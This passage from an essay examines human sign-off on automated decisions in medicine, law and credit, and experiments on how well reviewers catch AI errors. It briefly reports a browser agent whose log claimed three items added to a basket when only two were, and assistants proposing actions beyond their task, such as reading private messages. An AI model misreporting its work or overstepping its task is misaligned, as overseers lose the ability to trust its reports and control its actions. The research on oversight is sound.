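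According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months, so a physician approved every renewal covered by the published results. The results don't yet show what happens when a physician stops approving each renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report from about three months in, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. It also mentioned that outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

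### The dispute with the medical board

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter of 20 April to suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after it began. They argued that a professional must reassess patients at every refill, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated or unsuitable medicine for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce answered that a physician was reviewing every renewal for the time being, that practising doctors had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. It also criticised the board's members for writing the letter outside a public meeting. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that five AI specialists,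 none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot at the time. The board could still threaten the licence of a doctor who prescribed carelessly, but it could not stop the state from waiving the licence requirement for the pilot.

The state responded to the protest by removing two drugs from the list and forming a joint working group with the board. In October 2026 it approved three more health pilots. One of the companies, Nolla Health, had met the board beforehand, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the checks. Nolla's app photographs a patient's face, grades the acne and selects a cream or gel. It goes further than Doctronic by issuing first prescriptions, but only for eight medicines applied to the skin.

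| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the software prescribes | Renewals of about 190 medicines | First prescriptions and renewals of eight acne medicines |
| Physicians check before the pharmacy acts | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physicians check afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Later checks | 5 to 10 percent a month | At least 10 percent a month |
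| Pass mark in the contract | None in figures | 95 percent agreement with physicians, and no missed case that the app should have sent straight to a physician |

The numerical pass mark is the most useful addition. Doctronic would have missed it with its 91 percent agreement with the first reviewer but met it with its 97 percent figure, so the state will have to be strict about which figure counts. A third company, August AI, will renew prescriptions under a contract with clearer rules on liability, better access to health records and an outside evaluator, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

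### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts and bar associations have so far kept the requirement for a lawyer's signature. Every American state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions, and anyone else who gives legal advice or represents a client risks prosecution or an injunction for unauthorised practice. People may represent themselves, and companies may sell them forms and general information, but software that advises a person about her own case comes close to unauthorised practice. DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceptive claims and said it had never tested whether its product performed as well as a lawyer.

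A lawyer who uses software must still answer for the result. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, her signature on a court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her claims. If that is untrue, a judge can punish her and must normally hold her firm responsible too.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest lawyers' organisation in the country, applied the profession's ethical duties to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512* (July 2024). Under the opinion, lawyers need not become experts in the technology, but they must understand the limits of the tools they use and check the output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. A lawyer must check the authorities she cites to a court. But if software summarises many contracts, she may not have to read them all, provided she has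 tested it on a smaller set and found it accurate. The opinion is advisory because states make the binding rules.

The committee also said that a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing software to draft a pleading may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the software saved. The client therefore pays for the review, and the lawyer has no financial reason to skip it. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for that time. Her situation is closer to the case of the lender's refusals, and the financial pressure to sign without a proper review should be greatest there.

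Lawyers sometimes sign filings without checking them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by them when the judge asked for copies. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries in November 2025 and was growing daily. Many entries involve people without a licence who represented themselves, so the total overstates how often lawyers fail to check. It also omits invented citations that nobody noticed.

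Judges have raised the penalties as the cases multiplied. In May 2025 a court-appointed special master in California ordered two law firms, including the international firm K&L Gates, to pay about 31,000 dollars after invented legal citations nearly persuaded him. In September a California appeals court fined a lawyer 10,000 dollars for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama decided in July 2025 that fines were not deterring lawyers. She removed three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar, which can act against their licences.

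England's High Court took a similar step in June 2025. In one of two cases it heard together, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities he cited did not exist. The judges referred lawyers to their regulators and warned that anyone who puts false material before a court may face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, prosecution for perverting the course of justice.

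The threat to a licence doesn't make every lawyer read what she signs. Some sign unread work even though detection is unusually easy, because the opposing lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists and has a strong interest in doing so. Insurers' doctors have no opponent who reads their files, so they face a much smaller chance of detection and probably sign unread work too.

### Garfield.Law

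In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which it described as the first law firm to provide regulated legal services through AI. The firm works mainly through software, but the SRA still requires a licensed professional. Garfield.Law helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to 10,000 pounds. Its software writes a reminder for as little as 2 pounds, then a formal letter, and prepares the documents for a small claims court case.

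Before the SRA agreed, it asked how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system takes no step without the client's approval. It doesn't propose case law, because the regulator considered invented cases a high risk. Named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other firms. Its co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, checked every document himself at first and planned to move to checking samples.

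Garfield.Law and Doctronic therefore both move from full review to sampling while keeping a professional's name on the work. They differ mainly in what that professional risks. England's regulator kept solicitors personally responsible, so Young risks his career if his samples are too small, whereas Utah promised not to discipline the prescriber. A solicitor who answers for documents he has not read has a reason to choose the sample carefully, stop the system when errors increase, and refuse to expand faster than he can check. This is closer to oversight than to sign-off on each decision, but it keeps the incentive that makes a licence useful.

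Garfield.Law also does work that creditors would often have left undone. Few solicitors can profitably pursue a debt of £300, so the software takes little work away from them. Firms that copied the arrangement for divorces or evictions could take away more, because licensed people handle those cases now.

### Shortage, cost and professional incomes

Advocates of waivers in medicine mostly make the same argument, that automation would do work nobody does now. Doctronic told Utah in its proposal that all but five of the state's counties lacked enough primary care doctors in at least part of their area. A hospital executive quoted in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) expects up to 40 percent of the people who provide care today to have retired by 2035. Without automatic renewal, a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. Doctronic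 also says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so their sign-off was sometimes a formality even before the waiver.

Cost pressure has weakened sign-off in two ways. Utah openly waived the requirement for certain drugs and a limited period, and in return got data, staged checks and a right to cancel. Lawyers who file unread briefs and insurers' doctors who sign in bulk still sign but skip the review, and the public gets nothing for it. An open waiver at least lets a regulator see how the error rate changes as review declines, but it is also easier to copy. Doctronic's founders have talked to officials in several other states, and a state that grants a waiver on easier terms could attract the companies.

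The obvious objection to these rules is that they protect professional incomes. Economists have long argued that licensing restricts supply and raises prices. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) surveyed American workers and estimated that those with a compulsory licence earned about 18 percent more than comparable workers without one. A visit to a dermatologist costs 150 to 300 dollars, according to HealthDay, while Nolla's app costs about 5 dollars a month, though patients may have to pay for medicine separately. Doctors who defend the visit therefore have a financial interest in it. The members of Utah's medical board accused the state of letting financial motives override safety, but they could face the same accusation.

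Professionals can profit from a rule that is still right. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, said that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. If so, renewing prescriptions without a visit will sometimes continue the wrong treatment. Researchers could test this by comparing hospital admissions and abandoned treatments between patients whose renewals a doctor reviewed and patients whose renewals software issued alone. Utah plans to measure health outcomes in later stages. Until it does, neither the doctors' warnings nor the company's agreement rates settle the matter. The case for keeping the physician is strongest for drugs that need blood tests and weakest for acne cream.

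The professions' interest in protecting their income also has an advantage. Doctors and lawyers help enforce the sign-off rules because they lose work when someone evades them. Bar associations report unlicensed competitors, medical boards write to ministers, and the AMA and the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, both spoke out against the Utah pilot without waiting for a patient to complain. This partly selfish vigilance will sometimes keep out software that would have helped people, but it would help a regulator that has to find token review by inspection. Credit officers can't provide the same help because they have no licence or professional board.

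## Credit: a right to a human in Europe, a right to reasons in the United States

A credit officer has no licence to lose, so lending law protects refused applicants by giving them rights against the lender. In the EU, a refused applicant can now ask for a person to review the decision. In the United States, she can find out why the lender refused her, but the lender doesn't have to have anyone reconsider the decision.

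### From data to refusal

An automated lending decision goes from data to a score to a threshold, the sequence Rijo describes for automated decisions in general. The lender gathers the applicant's form, its own records about her, and usually a credit agency's report. A model built on past borrowers turns these into a score that reflects the chance she will not repay. The software then compares the score with a threshold the lender has chosen.

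The threshold depends on the lender's profit. Suppose a lender earns 100 on a loan of 2,000 if the borrower repays and loses the whole 2,000 if she does not. If the chance of default is p, the loan breaks even when 100 × (1 − p) = 2,000 × p, which gives a p of about 4.8 percent. The lender would lose money on average above that level, so it refuses an applicant with an estimated risk of 6 percent, although 94 out of 100 people like her would repay.

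People can take part in this process before the calculation as well as after it. Managers set the threshold, and officers handle borderline cases or appeals. A clerk can also check the data beforehand, and might notice a default that belongs to someone with the same name.

A loan officer reviewing a decision helps most when she has facts that the model lacked. If an applicant sends a payslip showing a recent raise, and the applicant's estimated risk of default falls from 6 to 3 percent, the officer can approve the loan under the lender's own rule. An officer who has only the model's data can repeat its calculation or follow her own impression of the applicant, and neither is obviously better than leaving the decision to the model.

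### Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive

The European right comes from Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the second Consumer Credit Directive. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The consumer then has a right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She may also give her point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her credit must promptly tell her about the refusal, the automated assessment, her right to a human one, and how to contest the result.

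The word "involves" makes the right much broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The SCHUFA judges had to interpret Article 22 generously to apply it to a credit score. Under Article 18, a lender cannot avoid the duty to explain by adding an officer who simply follows the score. Article 18 would also have changed what Svea Ekonomi could do in Finland, because it requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and bars them from taking that information from social networks.

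But a person reviews the decision only if the applicant asks, so a lender may still let software send every refusal if an exception to Article 22 applies. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and no minimum time per file, and does not specify what the reviewer must be able to see or change. In *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, the legal scholar Guillem Izquierdo doubts that these safeguards will help consumers much.

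Another paragraph of the Article limits the reviewer by allowing a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. An officer therefore cannot approve a refused loan out of sympathy. She needs new or corrected information that changes the assessment. If she approves a bad loan, her employer has broken the law and usually cannot cancel the contract. Upholding a bad refusal only loses her employer a small profit that it will never notice, so a cautious officer will uphold most refusals.

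### How the rule took effect

Governments had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Most missed the first deadline. The European Commission sent formal notices, which can lead to a court case, to 23 of the 27 member states for failing to report full implementation, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements*. Estonia's entry in the Commission's *JAN2026-NON-COM CYCLE* (2026) dates the notices to January 2026.

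Several countries had their rules in place by the second date. *Greece's New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026), from the law firm Bernitsas, confirms that the Greek law began to apply on 20 November, and Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) gives the same date for Ireland's regulations. The Dutch lower house approved its bill only on 6 October, and at the end of that month Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026) described the bill as still in the final stages of approval.

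National laws mostly repeat the directive's three rights because governments have little room to add to them. Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules* explains that the directive provides for maximum harmonisation, so states may adopt extra rules only on matters it does not regulate. A government that wanted to require a person to check every refusal before the lender sent it would probably have to show that the directive leaves this question open. The Platform Work Directive, by contrast, lets governments give couriers and drivers stronger protections than it requires.

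Germany put the right to human intervention into its data protection law and added stricter rules on data. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), a new section on scoring forbids using age, sex, name or address data to produce a probability score, which would rule out most of the factors that counted against the Finnish applicant. It is less clear how far the section covers scorecards that banks build for themselves. Another provision bars lenders from basing the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness on how many applications they approve. That discourages careless lending, but a bonus for each file closed would also encourage careless reviews.

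In Austria, Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026) locates the right to human review in section 17(5) of the new Consumer Credit Act. The financial regulator, the FMA, can inspect banks' procedures on site and act against serious or repeated violations that may affect many consumers (FMA, 2026). It does not decide individual claims, so a refused applicant whose reviewer never opened her file can report this to the FMA but has to go elsewhere to get the decision changed.

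The new rules also cover more loans. The old ones generally applied to loans from 200 to 75,000 euros, whereas the new ones have no minimum and go up to 100,000 euros. They also cover many interest-free instalment and "buy now, pay later" offers. A shop that lets customers pay an invoice later, without interest or a third-party lender, can stay outside the rules if it meets certain conditions.

If a payment company earns 2 euros on a 50-euro purchase, a ten-minute review by an employee who costs 30 euros an hour uses up the income from two and a half such purchases. Companies can afford this as long as few people ask for a review.

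The rules have applied for only a few weeks, so accounts of what lenders are changing are mainly lists of tasks and predictions. Legal 500 advises Irish firms to revise their credit assessments, automated decisions and customer information. The FMA's *Neue Regeln für Kredite*, from 1 December, tells Austrians that they can have a person check and explain an automated decision. Before the law took effect, Gerhard Wagner, who runs the information business of the Austrian credit agency KSV1870, told trend in *Das Nein zum Kredit kommt früher* that he expected slower decisions and more refusals. He also expected small retailers to stop offering credit or hand it over to an outside finance company. His agency sells credit checks, so it would benefit if retailers handed credit over, but his point that large firms already have risk departments is sound.

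Wagner also mentioned that consumers increasingly use AI to write their complaints, and that his agency receives pages of them. By making requests easier, AI could also lead more refused applicants to ask for human review, which would raise lenders' costs. If one in five asked, the online lender with 400 refusals a day would need nearly four officers for its reviews, instead of one working part-time.

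### Reasons without a reviewer

The American duty to give reasons began as a response to human prejudice. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, when lenders often refused married women credit in their own names or ignored part of their income. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, religion, national origin and age, and added a right to know the reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them.

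A lender that uses software must give a rejected applicant the actual reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the lender must disclose a factor that counted, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

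One method in the commentary compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 100 points, and those people average 45 for payment history, 35 for existing debt and 20 for time in their job. An applicant who scores 40, 10 and 5 fails with 55. She falls short of the averages by 5 points on payment history, 25 on debt and 15 on employment, so the lender names debt first and employment second. Software can make this comparison and print the letter without anyone reading it.

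The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, warned lenders in 2022 that they had to give reasons even if their model was too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation. That duty may discourage lenders from using models they cannot interpret, while giving them no incentive to employ a human reviewer.

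The notice is still useful to someone who knows that a stated reason is wrong. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can get a free copy of the credit report behind a refusal and dispute an entry, and the credit agency must normally investigate within 30 days. If it corrects the entry, she can apply again, but the lender has no general federal duty to reopen the first decision.

American law gives statistical systems more freedom than loan officers to consider an applicant's age. Regulation B lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as a predictor, provided that age does not count against anyone aged 62 or over. A loan officer who relies on judgement may generally consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness, such as how long the applicant's income will last.

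### How much lending is automatic

Figures from lenders and regulators show extensive automation but cannot be used to compare the two systems. Upstart, an American company whose software banks use to make personal loans, reported that in early 2025 it processed more than 90 percent of loans entirely without human involvement. The figure covers only loans that borrowers received, so it would be the same whether Upstart sent every refusal automatically or had people check them all.

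In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms reported that only 2 percent of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. At the time, the United Kingdom still had its version of Article 22. But the survey counted uses rather than decisions, so a program that refuses a thousand people a day would count the same as one that sorts emails. It also covered all of finance, and many lenders score applicants with simpler software that they may not call AI.

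These figures cannot show whether the law has slowed automation. Even if the measurements were comparable, American and European lenders would differ in size, products and available credit records. A more informative test would compare similar lenders in two EU countries that introduced Article 18 at different times. It would need to count refusals, requests for review and reversals, because a right nobody uses leaves the share of automated decisions unchanged.

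### When people do the harm

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that automation helped Black business owners get loans during the pandemic. The paper studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which private lenders distributed more than $800 billion to small American businesses. The government guaranteed every loan in full and fixed its size as a percentage of the firm's payroll, so lenders had no reason to refuse a firm because it might not repay. But they did have to choose whom to serve, because some received a hundred or a thousand times their usual number of applications.

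The researchers used public records of 11.8 million loans and predicted the race of the owners of 4.2 million borrowing businesses from their names and locations. They focused on first loans made before late February 2021, when the government began prioritizing small and minority-owned firms. Among online lenders with the most automated systems, 26.5 percent of loans went to Black-owned businesses, compared with 6.2 percent at the four largest banks and 3.3 percent at small banks. The online lenders made 17.4 percent of all loans but 53.6 percent of those to Black-owned firms.

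Different kinds of lender also attract different customers, so the researchers compared small banks that automated their processing during the program with similar banks that did not. The banks that automated increased their share of loans to Black-owned firms by 6 percentage points relative to the others, from a starting level of 4.4 percent. Adjusting for loan size, location and other characteristics reduced the increase to 4.3 points. Part of the improvement therefore came from cheaper processing, which made small loans worthwhile, and from reaching areas where the banks had few branches.

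A separate test used about 280,000 applications that the online marketplace Lendio sent to lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms did as well as others when their application went to an automated online lender. When it went to a conventional lender, they were 3.9 percentage points (12.3 percent) less likely to get a loan from that lender and 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan from anyone. Automated lenders' advantage for Black-owned firms was larger in places with more anti-Black prejudice, measured in six ways, including racist internet searches and tests of bias. Together these results are strong evidence that some human discretion was discriminatory.

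The software in the study checked payrolls and moved applications along, but did not predict default. A credit model can learn unequal patterns from past loans, which could not happen in this loan program. One of the researchers also worked for Ocrolus, a company that digitises financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. The main comparisons within banks and between lenders did not depend on those data.

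Evidence from American mortgages gives less support to the idea that loan officers cause most of the racial gap. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared lenders' decisions with those of government underwriting software that is not given the applicant's race. The software also approved minority applicants less often, largely because they had lower credit scores and more debt. Observable risk explained all but 1 to 2 percentage points of the difference in lenders' refusals, and other risk factors explained at least some of the rest. Discretion may have done more harm at the overloaded banks of 2020 because they had to decide quickly whose application to open first, while mortgage lenders have detailed files.

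Both studies are relevant to what kind of review the law should require. Making an officer decide every application would bring back officers' prejudices along with their judgement, and the cost would make lenders reluctant to offer small loans. Article 18 carries less of this risk, because the reviewer steps in only after a refusal and can only reverse it or let it stand. Reviewers could still help some groups more than others. A regulator could check for this by comparing reversal rates for similar applicants from different groups, if lenders recorded them.

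### Robo-signing

American courts did require a person to vouch for the facts in some foreclosures, but lenders turned the requirement into a formality. In about half the states, a lender normally has to go to court to take a borrower's home. It supports its claim with an affidavit in which an employee swears, from personal knowledge, how much the borrower owes and who owns the debt. When house prices collapsed, mortgage companies had far more cases than their staff could handle. The data company RealtyTrac counted 2.8 million properties with foreclosure filings in 2009.

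In 2010 a volunteer lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine questioned Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage. Stephan testified that he signed thousands of documents a month, by some accounts up to 10,000, without reading them in full, checking the attachments or appearing before the notary who certified his signature. At 10,000 a month, he would have had about a minute for each. Newspapers called the practice robo-signing. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America soon halted foreclosures.

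Federal regulators later examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 mortgage companies and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. Most of the unread affidavits therefore led to the same outcome a careful reader would have reached. But a small number of the sales should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a trial repayment plan. Someone reading the file could have noticed this, so signing without reading removed the only safeguard the rule provided.

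In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. About $1.5 billion went to people who had lost their homes, who each received between $1,000 and $2,000. Few individuals were punished. One who was, Lorraine Brown, had run DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for banks. She went to prison for five years after her staff forged signatures on more than a million documents.

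Every large servicer had to have a person swear to the facts, so none could gain an advantage by openly dropping the requirement. Instead, they competed to spend as little time as possible on each signature. Courts had accepted these affidavits for years before the borrower's lawyer questioned the signer under oath and learned how little time the signing took.

The settlement addressed the reasons nobody had read the files. The servicers had to ensure that signers reviewed the evidence and knew the facts they swore to. They had to check a statistically valid sample of affidavits at least every quarter, and could no longer pay staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. An independent monitor reported on whether they complied. Article 18 sets none of these requirements for the officer who reviews a refused loan.

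## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

The employees who signed foreclosure affidavits never read the files, so their failures don't show how a careful reviewer would perform. A law that makes firms pay for genuine review rests on the assumption that reviewers can recognise wrong outputs and so improve decisions, or at least prevent the worst ones. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, mostly on doctors and more recently on people supervising AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

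### Early evidence

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and policy scholar Ben Green, examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee software used by governments. Green concluded from earlier experiments that people can't do what most of these policies expect, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency that buys unreliable software and the vendor that sells it can both point to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes. He wanted agencies to show that their staff could oversee an algorithm before adopting it. Most laws instead require a reviewer and assume that a qualified person can do the job.

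A year later Dratsch and colleagues measured how far radiologists defer to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

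This comparison is between right and wrong suggestions rather than between advice and no advice, so part of the gap comes from the right suggestions helping. A hospital would also be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40. The experiment shows that even experts defer a great deal to suggestions, but it does not measure how often radiologists make mistakes when using a real product.

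Explaining a system's output doesn't reliably help reviewers catch its errors. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) describes an experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Their diagnoses were more accurate with an ordinary AI model and less accurate with a deliberately biased one, even when images showed what the biased model had relied on. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. These findings weaken the AI Act's assumption that an overseer who can interpret a system's output is well placed to reject it.

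Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while people who created content with AI tended to gain. Working together helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but hurt when the AI was better.

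The teams of people and AI in the analysis usually did better than people without AI, though summaries often make the result sound worse. For example, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) write in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that teams do worse on average than either alone. The result should encourage a doctor deciding whether to use software, but the analysis is discouraging for a lender deciding whether to keep officers beside software that already outperforms them.

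### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors did much better in an experiment with knee scans. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 scans for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without it, in random order and at least two weeks apart. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. The AI alone was right on about 91 percent of the scans, so clinicians and AI together did better than either alone.

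The clinicians made 290 mistakes in 8,000 diagnoses with the AI's help, compared with about 1,020 without it. In 132 of the 290, or 45.5 percent, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing its wrong one. The researchers attributed these mistakes to automation bias. The percentage is high partly because the AI's advice also led clinicians to correct 833 mistakes, which made the total much smaller.

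When the AI was wrong, the clinicians gave the right diagnosis in about 77 percent of cases without seeing its answer and about 67 percent after seeing it. This drop was far smaller than in the mammography experiment, probably in part because the researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes, warned them against relying on it completely, and displayed how reliable each diagnosis was. Dratsch and colleagues had instead started the mammography experiment with ten right answers from the AI. Even in the study with the warnings, all 20 clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

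Warnings and training don't always work this well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

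The researchers gave half the physicians recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the group with unaltered recommendations, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The averages cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large. Every physician had taken the course, which may have reduced the effect but did not remove it.

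Studies that plant errors in a machine's advice may exaggerate the danger in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real consultations that compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so the physicians apparently did not copy the chatbot's assessments. But this doesn't show that they would have caught a mistake, because a physician who ignores the chatbot can write the same notes as one who checks it carefully.

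### People who supervise AI agents

Reviewing an agent's work is harder than reviewing a single diagnosis, because a mistake may be in any of dozens of steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people who could program in Python each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent delivered code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

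The participants repaired 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79 percent of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners repaired 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, so a firm that appoints its most enthusiastic AI user as reviewer may be choosing badly.

In two other tasks, the agent's mistake was obvious because the checks failed. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after an obvious mistake, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that an obvious mistake makes people more attentive for a short time, though the second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop may be much smaller.

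Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology firm had the agent compare the price of annual aquarium passes for a family with the price of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, a participant using the agent to order a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed the log, although the basket contained only two.

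The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but hardly changed how often they judged the answer correctly, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable. A credit officer may react similarly to a loan refusal that comes with a fluent page of reasons.

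Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant for a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its task required. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, and 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages. They spent 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each.

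Some of these approvals were not clearly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would consider helpful. Excluding that item, they approved about 32 percent. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made people less careful.

Another of Yan's groups set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Most chose to have the assistant ask them each time, so they still received about 11 approval requests, and they approved 67 percent of the actions that reached them that they had not asked the assistant to take. Fewer requests did not make them more careful, though the comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and because they saw only the actions they had chosen to see.

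*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. Real work may make reviewers more careful, because a credit officer knows that a real person will be denied the loan. It could also make them less careful, because she reviews files all day, every day, while most participants in these experiments worked for an hour or two.

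### Why reviewers miss errors

People are bad at spotting things they rarely see. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target object. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. A credit officer who reads 24 files a day, and whose software wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred, sees a wrong refusal about once every four working days. An AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described the effect: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

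People also lose skill when a machine does the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this argument to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the ironies of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able she is to take over when it fails. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics found evidence of this. Before the clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, their doctors found potentially cancerous growths in 28 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study only compared two periods, so something other than AI may have caused the decline.

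Managers usually buy the software to save time, so reviewers get less time per case. In the knee experiment, the average time per scan fell from 14 seconds to 9.4 with the AI. If a lender saw its officers finish a file in eight minutes instead of 20, it could assign each officer 60 files a day instead of 24. An officer who investigated one file thoroughly would then fall behind on the others. The programmers who dealt with a hidden defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it spent 5.8. But repairing a defect takes time, so this does not prove that slower reviewers catch more errors.

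Disagreeing with a machine is usually harder and riskier for a reviewer than agreeing with it. An officer can accept an automated refusal with one click, but to reject it she has to write down her reasons and perhaps convince her manager. She can also blame the software for a mistake she accepted, but not for one she made by overruling it. So even a conscientious officer will tend to object only in the clearest cases.

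Reviewers also see the machine's answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues call the result anchoring, and distinguish it from approval fatigue, in which someone who receives too many requests stops paying attention to them. Giving each officer fewer files should reduce fatigue, but an officer with only one file a day can still anchor on the machine's score.

### The argument for removing reviewers

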